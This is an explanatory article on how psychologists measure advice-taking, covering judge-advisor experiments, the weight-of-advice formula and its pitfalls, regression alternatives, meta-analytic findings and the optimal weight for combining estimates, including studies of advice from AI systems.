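# Weight of advice, agreement rates and override rates: what measures of advice-taking can and cannot show

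## What is a judge-advisor experiment?

A judge-advisor experiment is a laboratory procedure that measures how much people change a judgment after seeing someone else's. One participant, the *judge*, answers a question, sees an *advisor*'s answer, and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be another person, a group or a computer system, but the judge alone decides. Psychologists have used the procedure since the 1990s. Its best-known measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far the judge moves from the first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. The weight is 0 if the judge keeps the first answer and 1 if the judge adopts the advice.

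Simpler measures of advice-taking are also used well beyond psychology. When an office gives its staff a computer's recommendation on each case, anyone with the records can count how often the final decision matches the recommendation (the *agreement rate*) or departs from it (the *override rate*). Researchers, companies and regulators use these rates to say whether people rely on AI systems too much or too little. It is easier to start with the laboratory, because an experimenter can know the judge's opinion before the advice, the advice, the final decision and usually the right answer, while office records seldom include all four.

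### One trial from start to finish

In an experiment reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty undergraduates in Israel answered fifteen questions on computers about the dates of historical events from the last 300 years, such as the year the Suez Canal first opened. In the first phase, students typed a best estimate for each question, along with low and high estimates meant to enclose the true date with 95% probability. They learned of a second phase only after answering all fifteen questions. They then saw each question again with their own earlier estimate and that of "advisor K", which were 1905 and 1830 in the paper's sample trial. The students typed a final estimate and could use K's figure or ignore it.

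The canal opened in 1869, so the student in the example was 36 years too late and K was 39 years too early. A student who settled halfway between the two guesses would have been less than two years off. Errors rarely cancel this well, but independent guesses often miss in different directions, so a compromise removes part of the error. This is why advice is worth having even from someone who knows no more than the judge.

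Yaniv never showed the students the correct dates. He paid them one shekel (about 30 US cents at the time) for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, on top of course credit or a flat fee of 12 shekels. The bonus makes it less likely that students ignored advice because they didn't care about the answer, since ignoring helpful advice could cost them a little money.

Advisor K was a real person, though not one the student could have met. For each question, the computer drew an estimate at random from a pool of 50 given by earlier participants, and it labeled each one with a different letter so that students would know it came from a new advisor. The advice therefore contained the sort of mistakes students would find if they asked their classmates. In a later experiment in the same paper, Yaniv had the computer produce the "advice" by a simple transformation of the judge's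 own first estimate. That let him set the distance between opinion and advice exactly, but it meant there was no real advisor.

Other experiments follow the same sequence but ask different questions. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) lists questions about distances between European cities, the calories in food, the salaries of business-school graduates and the results of college sports games. Such questions have known answers and need no training, but they favour people who grew up where the answers are better known. One earlier study asked French and Japanese students when the Empire State Building was finished. The Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate, and they took more advice. That might reflect Japanese culture, or only that the questions were harder for them, since people rely more on advice when a task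 is hard.

Schultze and Chen therefore built a task that needs almost no prior knowledge. The judge sees several imperfect measurements of a quantity and estimates its true value, and the advisor works from measurements of the same kind. If both have the same number of measurements, their estimates are equally good on average, and the experimenter knows that the best policy is to weight them equally. To simulate an expert advisor, the experimenter can give the advisor more measurements than the judge.

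### When the judge has to choose

Many decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, have no scale of possible answers, so experimenters ask participants for a choice instead of an estimate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied advice from one or several AI systems, describes trials in which participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features that the explanation had highlighted, which showed whether they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction again and gave a new confidence rating.

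When a question has only two possible answers, a judge whose first prediction matches the advice cannot move closer to it, although the judge's confidence may rise. A judge whose first prediction differs can keep it or switch. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, notes that researchers usually score such tasks by the proportion of decisions in which the judge's final answer matches the advice, and that the precision of this score depends heavily on the number of decisions. With ten questions, the score can change only in steps of ten percentage points. A numerical estimate gives a graded measure from a single question, which is the main reason laboratory researchers tend to prefer estimates. People in offices and courtrooms mostly make choices, so the graded measure is often unavailable in practical settings.

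### Advice after the first answer, or alongside the question

In both experiments the judge answered before seeing any advice, which researchers call a *sequential* design. In a *concurrent* design the judge sees the advice alongside the question from the start and answers once. For example, a doctor who reads a scan before opening the software's report is working sequentially, but if the software's marks appear as soon as the scan loads, the doctor is working concurrently.

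In a concurrent design, the judge gives no answer before seeing the advice, so an experimenter can't directly measure how far the advice moved her. If she sees 1830 beside the Suez question and answers 1850, she may have been about to write 1905 and moved most of the way toward the advice, or she may have thought of 1850 unaided. An experimenter can partly get round this by giving the same questions to a second group without advice and comparing the averages. The comparison shows how far the advice shifted the group, but not which judges moved or on which questions.

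In sequential designs, people answer before they see the advice, a step that most people at work do not take. Someone who has just typed an answer also has a reason to defend it. A weight of advice measured this way describes people who formed an opinion first, and it may not apply to those who never form one.

### Where the procedure came from

Judge-advisor experiments were first designed to study management. Brehmer and Hagafors (1986) presented *Use of experts in complex decision making* as a paradigm for the study of staff work, in which a person in charge must make a decision based on experts' reports. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) named the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. As Treffenstädt reconstructs their reasoning, they saw a gap between research on group decisions, which dealt mostly with equals who settle on an answer together,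 and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Advice fits neither because several people contribute but one is responsible for the decision. Separating the roles and removing most of the social contact let researchers isolate the effect of the advice itself.

*Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) examined why people take advice at all. Participants received low, medium or high levels of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then got advice but no further feedback. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer read as reluctance to reject help outright. All judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the amount grew with the gap in experience, as expected if they were trying to be more accurate. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most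 important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a wish to share responsibility. These are interpretations, and the last result might instead reflect extra care when the stakes are high. The experiment makes it hard to treat movement toward advice as a sign of only one thing.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight that judges gave to advice in three studies, and in a fourth they asked how much judges would pay for it. Judges favoured their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger called *egocentric discounting*. They attributed this to judges knowing the reasons behind their own estimates but not those behind the advisor's. They also found that advisors' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain.

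### How computers took the advisor's place

Judge-advisor experiments needed little change to make a machine the advisor. Treffenstädt observes that in many of them the advisor was already just a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier studies. Forecasting researchers had also tried advice that was openly statistical from early on. Lim and O'Connor (1995), whose work both Yaniv and Treffenstädt discuss, asked people to combine their own forecasts with statistical ones and found that people favored their own even though the statistical forecasts were better.

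The concern about relying too much on machines arose separately, in the study of automation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished *misuse* of automation from *disuse*. These are now called *over-reliance* (following advice that the judge should have rejected) and *under-reliance* (rejecting advice that the judge should have followed). Much current research on AI assistance studies this concern using a procedure from the psychology of advice.

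Using the same procedure lets researchers compare quite different advisors on one scale. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared forecasts that participants revised after a recommendation from a company's AI system, a personal AI system or a human expert. In rounds where participants saw both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's system and 0.28 on the personal one. Two simultaneous advisors fit the original scheme less well, because it assumes that the judge moves between two numbers. Chatbots fit it even less well, since their answers can be partly right or can address questions with no agreed right answer.

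Making the machine the advisor is also a choice about how to divide the work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls it the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts, and tests an alternative in which person and machine first judge each case independently. The alternative was more accurate on every dataset in the paper. In the paper's statistical model, the advisor arrangement was less accurate because people did not distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough and relied on AI advice too little overall.

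### What the laboratory leaves out

Advice outside the laboratory usually comes in a conversation with someone the judge knows, but in experiments it seldom does. A 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covered 129 separate samples of judges. The judges received advice by computer in 111 samples, in writing in 12, by telephone in two, face to face in two and by webcam in one. Most studies kept judge and advisor anonymous, and too few allowed conversation for the analysts to test how it affects advice-taking.

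Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, sorted 143 articles into two largely separate streams. In the larger one, with 121 articles, participants are mostly students and lay people. They typically work alone, receive an anonymous peer's opinion whether they want it or not, and decide within minutes for a small payment. The other stream, with 22 articles, follows managers and chief executives who choose whom to ask, often know their advisors, and may take months to decide. A bad choice of advisor can damage their status or reputation. These studies rely largely on what managers recall afterwards and provide little evidence of how far any one piece of advice moved them.

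The lack of a relationship between judge and advisor probably affects the results. Harvey and Fischer suspected that judges take a token amount of advice partly because advisors may stop helping a judge who ignores them. Most experiments cannot check this, because the advisor never learns what the judge did. Even when Sniezek and colleagues brought real advisors into the laboratory in 2004, the advisors wrote down their recommendations in a separate room from the judges and had no further contact with them. Treffenstädt instead studied how advisors reacted to judges who had clearly used or clearly disregarded their advice.

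Advisors may also have interests of their own. A salesperson's recommendation deserves less weight than a disinterested one, and someone who has learned this will be somewhat wary in the laboratory too. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, makes a similar point about egocentric discounting: participants would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory too much trust can harm them. Experimenters can call this wariness a mistake only within the experiment, where they have made sure the advice is honest.

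The experiment also leaves out changes over time. The usual analysis scores each question by its final answer, and *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) points out that this overlooks how judges can learn from advice and make better first estimates later on. When the advisor is software, some of the other omissions matter less, because a program can't be offended when someone ignores its advice. Repetition matters more, because an employee may see the same system's recommendations thousands of times, under a supervisor who will ask questions if things go wrong. An hour with fifteen questions is a poor model of that.

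### Reliance, deference and abdication

*Reliance* is acting on advice. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind, because people may also follow a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. *Deference* is a kind of reliance in which the judge adopts an answer because of who or what gave it, without having worked out for herself that it is right. Everyone defers to doctors and timetables. Deference is reasonable, or *warranted*, when the judge has adequate grounds for thinking the advisor more likely to be right than she is. *Abdication* is following advice without such grounds and without being ready to depart from it.

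Two students might both change their Suez answer from 1905 to 1830. The first has seen K do better than she did on a dozen similar questions, and she would have refused an answer of 1630. The second wants to go home and copies whatever number appears. Both have a weight of advice of 1 and count as agreeing with the advisor. Both also end up three years further from the truth than they began, so accuracy does not distinguish them either. The students differ in what they knew about K and what they would have done with a worse number, but the trial recorded neither. With any measure of advice-taking, it is hard to know how much a figure for what judges did can show about the quality of their reliance.

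## How is weight of advice calculated, and when does it mislead?

An experimenter needs three numbers from a trial to calculate the weight of advice (WOA): the judge's initial judgment, the advice, and the judge's final judgment. The formula is

WOA = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a judge first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and ends at 130, she has moved 30 of the 100 units between her first estimate and the advice, so her WOA is 0.3. The calculation also works when the advice is below the first estimate, because both differences are then negative and the signs cancel. The units cancel too, so an experimenter can average WOAs from questions about kilometres, calories and dates.

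Turned around, the formula gives the final judgment:

final = WOA × advice + (1 − WOA) × initial

The measure is called a "weight" because, in this form, the final judgment is a weighted average of the judge's first estimate and the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of a judge who moves from 150 to 155 after advice of 163. Her weight on the advice is 0.38, which leaves 0.62 for her first estimate. The weight would be the same however she arrived at 155. She may have compared the two estimates and leaned toward her own, or she may just have preferred a rounder number.

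Researchers report this quantity in several forms. Harvey and Fischer called it the advice-taking score. Yaniv instead reported the weight judges placed on their own opinion. That weight is (advice − final) / (advice − initial), or 1 − WOA, so the judge who moved from 100 to 130 gets 0.7. A reader who mistakes this weight for WOA will interpret strong discounting of advice as heavy reliance on it.

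Another variant uses absolute values, |final − initial| / |advice − initial|, which ignores the direction of the move. A judge who starts at 100, sees 200 and drops to 70 has a WOA of −0.3 under the signed formula but 0.3 under the absolute one, the same score as a judge who went up to 130. Yaniv's mirror measure has a similar problem with absolute values. A judge who starts at 100, sees 200 and ends at 230 gets a weight of 0.3 on her own opinion, although she moved further from it than the advisor suggested.

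### Small gaps, overshoots and undefined cases

The formula works well when the advice is some way from the first estimate and the final judgment lands between them. Otherwise, it can give strange results, as these invented cases show.

| Initial | Advice | Final | WOA | Absolute version | WOA after the usual recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 130 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 70 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
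| 100 | 200 | 230 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 102 | 110 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 102 | 95 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | undefined | undefined | dropped |

When the advice equals the initial judgment, the denominator is zero and WOA is undefined. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) had to drop such cases in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, which uses data from a Norwegian television game show. Contestants estimate things like how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and they can ask for an estimate from family and friends, from celebrities, or from viewers in their hometown. Contestants received advice 147 times, and in three cases it matched their own estimate exactly. An average WOA therefore describes only the cases in which judge and advisor disagreed.

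A small gap between the first estimate and the advice causes more trouble than no gap, because the result looks like an ordinary data point. The judge in the table who saw advice of 102 and ended at 110 probably just reconsidered the question, but her WOA is 5. If nine other judges each have a WOA of 0.3, adding her raises the average from 0.3 to 0.77.

Researchers usually recode WOA values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Such values are rare, typically under 5% of cases, though in the game show there were ten among 144, four below 0 and six above 1. Recoding stops one odd trial from dominating the average, but it also introduces a bias. Suppose ten judges start at 100, see advice of 120, ignore it and re-estimate from scratch. Five end at 90 and five at 110. Their WOAs are −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average to 0. After recoding, the values are 0 and 0.5, and the average of 0.25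 makes random changes look like moderate use of advice.

The same thing happens in reverse at the top of the scale. If ten judges accept the advice of 120 but add some noise, so that half end at 110 and half at 130, recoding turns the true average of 1 into 0.75. Recoding therefore pulls averages toward the middle, and whether it raises or lowers them overall depends on the data. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, recoding lowered the average WOA for a human expert's advice from 0.44 to 0.42 and left the average for a company's AI system at 0.38. Raising the minimum gap that a round needed to count, from anything above zero up to ten units, moved no average by more than about 0.02. The forecasts could run from 0 to 1,000, so tiny gaps were probably uncommon. These choices would matter more in a task where most people give similar answers.

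### The weight changes with the distance

Even with clean data, WOA depends partly on how far the advice is from the judge's first estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) tested this in six experiments in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In the first, 27 undergraduates estimated 60 airline distances between European capitals. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5%, but the students believed it came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study.

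When advice was tested at fifteen distances from students' own estimates, its weight was low for very near advice, rose steeply, and then declined slowly as the distance grew. Earlier studies had concluded that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. Yaniv, for instance, had sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and found the highest weights for near advice. The weight of very near advice was low in the fifteen-distance test because many students kept their first estimate. Students did this about 80% of the time when the advice was 5% away, and this share fell quickly until the gap reached about 20%. Some of them may have considered the advice and decided that the difference was too small to bother with.

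Near advice still affected the students' confidence, which they rated on a seven-point scale before and after receiving it. Confidence rose most when the advice was close to a student's initial estimate, and the increase disappeared once the gap passed about 35–40%. If the advice made a student more confident in an estimate she left unchanged, her WOA would be 0, the same as that of a student who never looked at the advice.

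Students kept moving their estimates further as the advice got further away, even while the weight was falling. A hypothetical judge who moves 15 units toward advice 60 units away has a WOA of 0.25, while one who moves 3 units toward advice 10 units away has a WOA of 0.3. The first judge moved five times as far but has the lower score. So if one advisor's estimates usually fall within 5% of the judges' own and another's fall about 30% away, their average WOAs will probably differ even if judges regard them as equally good. An experimenter comparing the advisors has to match the distances or include distance in the analysis.

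### An average can describe nobody

Suppose two groups of ten judges all start at 100 and see advice of 200. In the first group, every judge moves to 140. In the second, four judges adopt 200 and six stay at 100. Both groups have an average WOA of 0.4 and an average final estimate of 140, even though everyone in the first group compromised and no one in the second did.

The difference can greatly affect accuracy. If the true answer is 150, each judge in the first group misses by 10 and each in the second misses by 50. If the true answer is 200, each judge in the first group misses by 60, while the second group has four perfect answers and six that miss by 100, an average of 60. The strategies therefore produce different average errors when the truth lies between the two estimates and the same average error when it lies outside them, but the average WOA is 0.4 in every case.

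Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people revising an estimate tend either to choose between their own figure and the other person's or to average the two. A histogram of WOAs therefore often has three peaks, at 0, around 0.5 and at 1. Løhre and Halkjelsvik compiled rates from four laboratory studies, including Soll and Larrick's, in which participants rejected the advice entirely in 25% to 60% of cases and adopted it entirely in 2% to 13%. In Soll and Larrick's data, 17% to 25% of judgments were close to an even split.

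The game-show contestants behaved differently. They adopted the advice entirely 22% of the time and rejected it entirely 12% of the time, and another 22% of their final answers had a WOA between 0.4 and 0.59. Their average WOA was 0.58. Løhre and Halkjelsvik had planned to compare contestants who always followed advice, always ignored it or always compromised, but too few stuck to one strategy. This is weak evidence that people do not have fixed strategies, because each contestant had only three chances to ask for advice.

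Difficulty with averaging does not explain the peak at 0. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compared participants revising their own estimate after seeing someone else's with participants combining other people's estimates. Participants often ignored the advice when revising but averaged when combining, even though both tasks gave them the same feedback on the accuracy of the earlier judgments.

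### Decline, adopt or compromise

Himmelstein and Budescu present a statistical model that treats these strategies separately. It is called a *dual-hurdle* model and has two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice (WOA = 0), adopts it (WOA = 1) or compromises, and the model estimates a probability for each. The second stage applies only to judges who compromise, and it estimates how far between 0 and 1 they move and how much they vary. The average WOA then comes out as

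average WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among compromisers

Suppose that 50% of judges decline the advice, 10% adopt it, and 40% compromise with an average weight of 0.5. The overall average is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30. This average is low because half the judges declined; those who compromised gave the two estimates equal weight on average. Seen alone, the 0.30 could be misread as showing that judges trust themselves more than twice as much as the advisor.

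Now suppose that a redesign of the experiment raises the average to 0.40. The share who decline could have fallen from 50% to 30% while the share who compromise rose from 40% to 60%, which gives 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.5. Or the share who compromise could have stayed at 40% while their average weight rose to 0.75, which gives 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.75. These changes call for different explanations, and the average WOA alone cannot distinguish them.

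Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three earlier datasets with the model. In the data from Schultze and colleagues, very near advice got low weight because more judges declined it at the first stage. Judges' general tendency to favour their own estimates came from the second stage, where even those who compromised leaned toward their own estimates. In another dataset, which compared advice from algorithms with advice from people, the two differed in how often participants adopted the advice entirely, but not in how far the compromisers moved. All three datasets had the three-peaked pattern and substantial differences between individuals in how often they chose and how often they averaged.

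The model rests on some assumptions. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort one, but the data contain only the numbers people typed. Someone may think for a long time before declining advice, or average the two estimates without thinking. Rounding can also put a judge in the wrong category. If she starts at 100, sees advice of 104, settles on 102 and then rounds to the nearest ten, she ends at 100 and the model counts her as having declined. This would happen most often when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate, where the rate of declining is highest, so rounding may cause some of that peak.

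Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, used the same kind of model in a meta-analysis of 49 judge-advisor studies with more than 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, and participants fully adopted advice relatively rarely. But the mix of strategies varied widely between studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

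Compromise can be the most common strategy even if, as Løhre and Halkjelsvik hold, complete rejection is the most common response in the laboratory. Compromise covers every WOA between 0 and 1, while rejection is a single value. If 40% of judges reject the advice, 10% adopt it and 50% compromise by various amounts, 0 is the most common WOA and compromise is the most common strategy.

### Fitting a weight instead of dividing

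Another approach avoids the fraction altogether. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, acknowledge that ratios like WOA are easy to calculate and interpret. Their objection is that a ratio mixes something from inside the judge (her own estimates) with something from outside (the advice) in a single number, and then treats that number as the thing to explain. They propose estimating the weight with a regression that predicts the final judgment:

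final = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial + error

Here *w* plays the same role as WOA, but the analyst estimates it from many trials together by choosing the value that minimizes the errors. In the *mixed-effects* version that Rebholz and colleagues use, *w* can differ between judges and between questions, and the analyst can test whether it changes with, for example, the judge's expertise or the source of the advice.

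Most of the awkward cases in the table then become harmless. A trial in which the advice matches the initial judgment no longer requires dividing by zero and just carries no information about *w*. A judge who moves from 100 to 110 after advice of 102 no longer gets a WOA of 5, because almost all of her movement counts as error. Researchers don't have to recode any values to 0 or 1. The equation also extends to several advisors, with one weight for each, and Rebholz and colleagues list other extensions, including nonlinear ways of using advice.

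A fitted weight alone does not reveal the strategies judges use. If four judges adopt the advice and six decline it, all with the same gap between their initial estimate and the advice, the fitted weight is 0.4, the same as the average WOA. If the same people adopt every time, a mixed-effects model with enough trials per person will show that individual weights differ widely. If each person sometimes adopts and sometimes declines, every individual weight will be intermediate, and the analyst needs something like the dual-hurdle model to see the pattern.

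### When the two methods disagree

The choice between averaging ratios and fitting a weight can change the result considerably, as it did in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. In the experiment, 69 participants in a university course played city managers making forecasts, such as the number of applications to a municipal grant program. The experimenters wrote all the advice beforehand instead of using a live AI system, so the company's system ("enterprise AI"), the personal AI and the human expert differed in their labels and in the tasks that went with them. The table covers rounds with a single source of advice, 138 per source.

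| Source of advice | Fitted weight, all rounds pooled | Average WOA |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

For enterprise AI, the same rounds produce a fitted weight of 0.65 but an average WOA of 0.38. The two differ because large disagreements count more toward the fitted weight. The fitted weight is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, a method called least squares. With one advisor, it equals an average of the individual WOAs, with each round weighted by the square of the difference between the first forecast and the advice.

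Suppose a participant completes two rounds. In the first, the advice is 10 units from her forecast and she ignores it, so her WOA is 0. In the second, the advice is 100 units away and she moves 70 units toward it, so her WOA is 0.7. Her average WOA is 0.35. The least-squares calculation instead weights each round by the squared distance between the advice and her forecast, which is 100 for the first round and 10,000 for the second. The second round therefore almost entirely determines the fitted weight, which is 0.69.

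The 0.65 therefore means that participants moved a larger share of the way in rounds where the enterprise AI's forecast was far from their first one. They may have guessed wildly on the hardest tasks and welcomed a better forecast. In that case a modest number of rounds could account for much of the estimate, which would fit the wide 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.79. The average WOA, by contrast, gives equal weight to a ten-unit disagreement and a hundred-unit one, and to every participant.

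Even the ranking of the three sources depends on the method, with enterprise AI first by fitted weight and last by average WOA. Neither ranking is well supported, because the intervals for the fitted weights overlap heavily and pairwise comparisons of average WOA give p-values from 0.18 to 0.48, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Each source also had its own forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks.

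The disagreement grows if one reads the weight as a measure of trust. Under the paper's model, a participant who gives advice a weight *w* acts as though the advice were *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as her own forecast. At a weight of 0.65, she treats the enterprise AI's advice as almost twice as precise as her own forecast, and at 0.38, as about three-fifths as precise. This reading assumes that participants combine forecasts as weighted averages, which the three-peaked distributions put in doubt.

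The fitted weight is better for predicting final forecasts in units, where large disagreements matter most, as they would for a city budgeting for the applications, while the average WOA is better for describing how a typical participant responded in a typical round. Readers need to know which of the two a report means by "the weight on AI advice".

### Influence outside the formula

Both methods rely on the difference between a judge's first and final answers, which can have causes other than advice. People sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks them again. The City Manager experiment had no group that made two forecasts without seeing advice, so some of the movement may have been ordinary reconsideration. Estimates can also move toward a random number, an effect known as *anchoring*, which Rebholz, Röseler and Groß review alongside advice-taking in *Assimilation to External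 Cues*. If seeing 200 on a passing bus would have moved a judge's estimate toward 200, a WOA of 0.3 doesn't show that she accepted a recommendation. Showing some judges an irrelevant number instead of advice would help to separate anchoring from advice-taking.

Advice can also change what a judge believes without changing her estimate. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that research on single best guesses has led to a narrow view of what heeding advice means. They distinguish a change in the best guess from a change in the probabilities a person attaches to different answers. For example, a judge may estimate 100 and think the truth is between 50 and 150. After seeing advice of 105, she may keep her estimate but feel sure that the truth is between 90 and 110. Her WOA is 0 even though the advice has made her more confident, and if the advisor made the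 same mistake as she did, she is now more confident in a wrong answer.

WOA's largest omission is advice that arrives before the first estimate. Suppose a colleague tells a city planner that the sensible way to forecast bus ridership is to start from last year's count. She does so and writes 5,000. The colleague then gives his own forecast of 5,200, and she keeps hers. Her WOA is 0, although she reached her answer by following his advice. If his forecast had also been 5,000, her WOA would be undefined. An experimenter can reduce the problem by keeping judge and advisor apart until the judge has answered, but people who work together every day are seldom separated this way.

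In a concurrent design there is no initial judgment for the formula to subtract, and comparing advised with unadvised judges gives at best a ratio for the whole group. If the unadvised judges average 100, the advice is 200 and the advised judges average 130, the group moved 0.3 of the way to the advice. The figure would be the same whether ten advised judges all said 130 or three said 200 and seven said 100.

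Regression can partly work around the missing judgment. Rebholz and colleagues apply their method to *sequential collaboration*, in which each person sees the previous person's estimate and can leave it or change it, much as editors do with an online encyclopedia. Nobody in the chain makes an independent first estimate, so the model measures only how closely each new entry follows the one before. An entry can be close to the previous one because the person deferred to it, or because she checked it and found it correct. For example, the record is the same whether a planner copies 5,000 from the screen or would have written 5,000 unaided.

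## How much weight do people give advice, and how much should they give?

Most judge-advisor experiments report WOA, so analysts can pool it across studies despite its defects. The 2022 meta-analysis combined 346 average weights from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants. The overall mean was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which means that people moved, on average, about two-fifths of the way toward the advice.

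The interval is narrow because the pool is large, but individual results varied widely. Sampling error accounted for only 0.16% of the variation, and the rest came from differences between samples and between conditions within a sample. If the true averages follow a bell curve with the spread the analysts estimated, about 95% of them lie between 0.07 and 0.71, so an average WOA of 0.25 or 0.55 in an experiment is not unusual.

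The way experimenters described the advisor predicted the weight better than anything else.

| Description of the advisor | Mean WOA | After adjusting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The last column adjusts for the possibility that some studies stayed unpublished because of their results. Small studies are less precise than large ones, but without this bias their results should scatter evenly around the mean. In the pooled data, small studies that found low weights seemed to be missing (p = 0.012), so the adjustment adds hypothetical ones. The same test found no significant sign of missing studies within any of the three groups, so the adjusted figures are rough. If they are right, people give advice less weight than the published studies suggest.

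Participants gave an advisor they knew nothing about barely more weight than one described as poor. The analysts concluded that the weight given to these two kinds of advisor did not differ, although the difference was statistically significant in one of their models (p = 0.037). The participants' age, gender and national culture did not predict how much advice they took. The advice's actual accuracy did not predict it either once the analysts took other features into account, but they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results.

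When the description of the advisor was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of share prices. They may have felt less sure on the uncertain questions, or thought that other people's opinions help to settle a matter of taste. However, the two figures come from different studies, which also differed in other ways, and the subjective or uncertain group mixes matters of taste with forecasts that will eventually prove right or wrong.

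The analysts call 0.5 the rational weight, so they interpret 0.39 as evidence that people take too little advice. But 0.5 is the best weight only under certain assumptions about the judge's and advisor's errors.

### The weight that minimises error

Suppose that neither the judge nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low, so the judge's first estimate and the advice each equal the true value plus a random error. Let σJ and σA be the standard deviations of the judge's and the advisor's errors, which measure how far each typically misses. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and approaches 1 when they tend to make the same mistakes.

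A judge who gives the advice a weight w ends up with an error that is a weighted mix of the two original errors. The variance of this final error, which is the average squared miss, is

variance = w²σA² + (1 − w)²σJ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσJσA

The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero. Solving for that point gives the best weight:

w* = (σJ² − ρσJσA) / (σJ² + σA² − 2ρσJσA)

If the two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, w* is 0.5. Most researchers have this case in mind when they say that people should average.

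If the judge typically misses by 20 and the advisor by 10, and their errors are still independent, w* is 400 / 500 = 0.8. The judge should put 80% of the weight on the advice and 20% on her own estimate, which contains some information that the advice lacks. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same rule for independent errors. In its example, the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, so she should put 75% of the weight on the advice.

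If the judge and advisor miss by 20 and 10 as before but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, w* is 300 / 300 = 1, so the judge should adopt the advice completely. With these numbers, her estimate is equivalent to the advisor's plus unrelated noise, as could happen if both had read the same report and she remembered it less well. Mixing her estimate with his would make the answer worse.

The next table shows the error variance at different weights when the judge typically misses by 20 and the advisor by 10.

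| Weight on advice | Variance, independent errors | Variance, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 247 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 112 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

If errors are independent, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 has an error variance of 205, more than two and a half times the 80 she would have with a weight of 0.8. Her typical error is about 14.3 at a weight of 0.3, 11.2 at 0.5 and 8.9 at 0.8. Adopting the advice completely gives a typical error of 10, which is better than averaging but slightly worse than a weight of 0.8.

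The best weight can exceed 1. If the correlation in this example rises to 0.8, the formula gives 1.33. The judge's errors are then mostly exaggerated versions of the advisor's, so if his estimate is higher than the truth, hers is probably higher still. By moving past his estimate, she cancels part of the error they share. Few people would do this deliberately, and recoding all WOAs above 1 would hide it if they did.

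If either person has a consistent bias, the formula still gives the best weight if average squared errors replace the variances and the average product of the two people's errors replaces ρσJσA. A shared tendency to guess too high therefore has much the same effect as correlated errors.

### How much does the wrong weight cost?

Judges lose little accuracy when the weight they give advice is slightly off the best weight. Suppose the judge and advisor both typically miss by 10 and their errors are independent. The variance of the judge's error is 100 if she ignores the advice and 50 if she gives it the best weight, 0.5. At the meta-analytic mean weight of 0.39, the variance is about 52, so she gets 95% of the possible benefit. At 0.27 it is about 61, and she gets most of the benefit.

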